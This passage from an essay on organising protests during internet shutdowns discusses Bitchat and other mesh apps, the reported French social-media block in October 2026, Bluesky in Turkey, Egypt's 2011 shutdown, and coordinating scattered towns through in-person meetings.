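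Bitchat's downloads have jumped during several crises, with nearly 50,000 in one day in Nepal in September 2025 and more than 91,000 in five days in India in July 2026, according to Huxiu's *推特创始人做了个不需要网络的聊天App，在法国杀疯了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Download counts do not measure how many people sent messages or whether those messages arrived. Safety is also uncertain. In 2020 cryptographers showed that Bridgefy, which had become popular with protesters in Hong Kong, let attackers track users and read their messages.

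The larger problem is distance. Huxiu gives Bitchat's theoretical range without the internet as about 300 metres, and the network gets stronger as the crowd gets denser. A village 15 kilometres away is at 50 times that range. Mesh apps can help a crowd that has already gathered, but they do little for the scattered people who depend most on the internet. Meshtastic, which some Delhi protesters also used, relies on small separate radios that can reach several kilometres, but somebody has to buy them and hand them out in advance.

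French protesters prepared for a shutdown that may never have happened. After huge demonstrations over the cost of living on 17 October 2026, a former prime minister, Gabriel Attal, proposed blocking social media during riots. Four days later, a fault cut off millions of customers of the phone company Orange for several hours, and Bitchat became France's most downloaded social networking app. People organised the next protests, on 24 October, through Telegram and Signal and shared an online map of 662 actions (Boero 2026, *Carte gratuite, Telegram et BitChat*).

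The news site Blast then reported that the government had asked four phone companies to suspend social networks for that day. RTL's *Manifestations du 24 octobre* (2026) notes that some services malfunctioned over the weekend, while The Rio Times' *France Weighed Cutting Social Media Access* (2026) says that nothing was cut. A protester whose message fails to send cannot tell whether the government ordered a block or the phone mast was overloaded, and suspicion of a block may make people trust the network less next time.

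### Taking contacts elsewhere, and meeting

People on most platforms lose their contacts if they leave, so even an unpopular owner can keep its users. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, lets users move to another server and bring their followers. Bluesky runs on an open system that other companies' apps can use. In April 2025, after mass protests over the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Bluesky hid 72 accounts from users in Turkey at the authorities' request, but some independent apps could still show them. This is modest evidence that an open system makes it harder to hide accounts. However, few people used those apps, and Turkey could have blocked them too. An open system also doesn't help while the internet is shut off.

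Losing the internet sometimes brings people together. Egypt's government cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011, during an uprising. Hassanpour (2014) argues that this made the unrest worse, because people who had ignored the protests now noticed them, and others went outside to find out what was happening. He also argues that protest spread to more places once people could no longer go online to follow events in one square. But someone on an isolated farm could walk for an hour without learning what many Egyptians could learn by walking down the street.

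Scattered people can agree in advance on what to do if the network fails, such as meeting outside the town hall at noon on the following Saturday. The police may also hear of the plan, but nobody has to send a message to carry it out.

Local meetings could also replace the false head count in the ten towns, though slowly. If one trusted person from each town drove to a shared meeting every week and brought back the true number of people protesting, one more person would join each week, and it would take nearly two years for all hundred to act. Collecting promises would be much faster. Each town could hold a meeting to find out who would act if everyone else did, then send someone to the shared meeting with the names. Together, the ten travellers would have a hundred names, and they could set a date for everyone to act.
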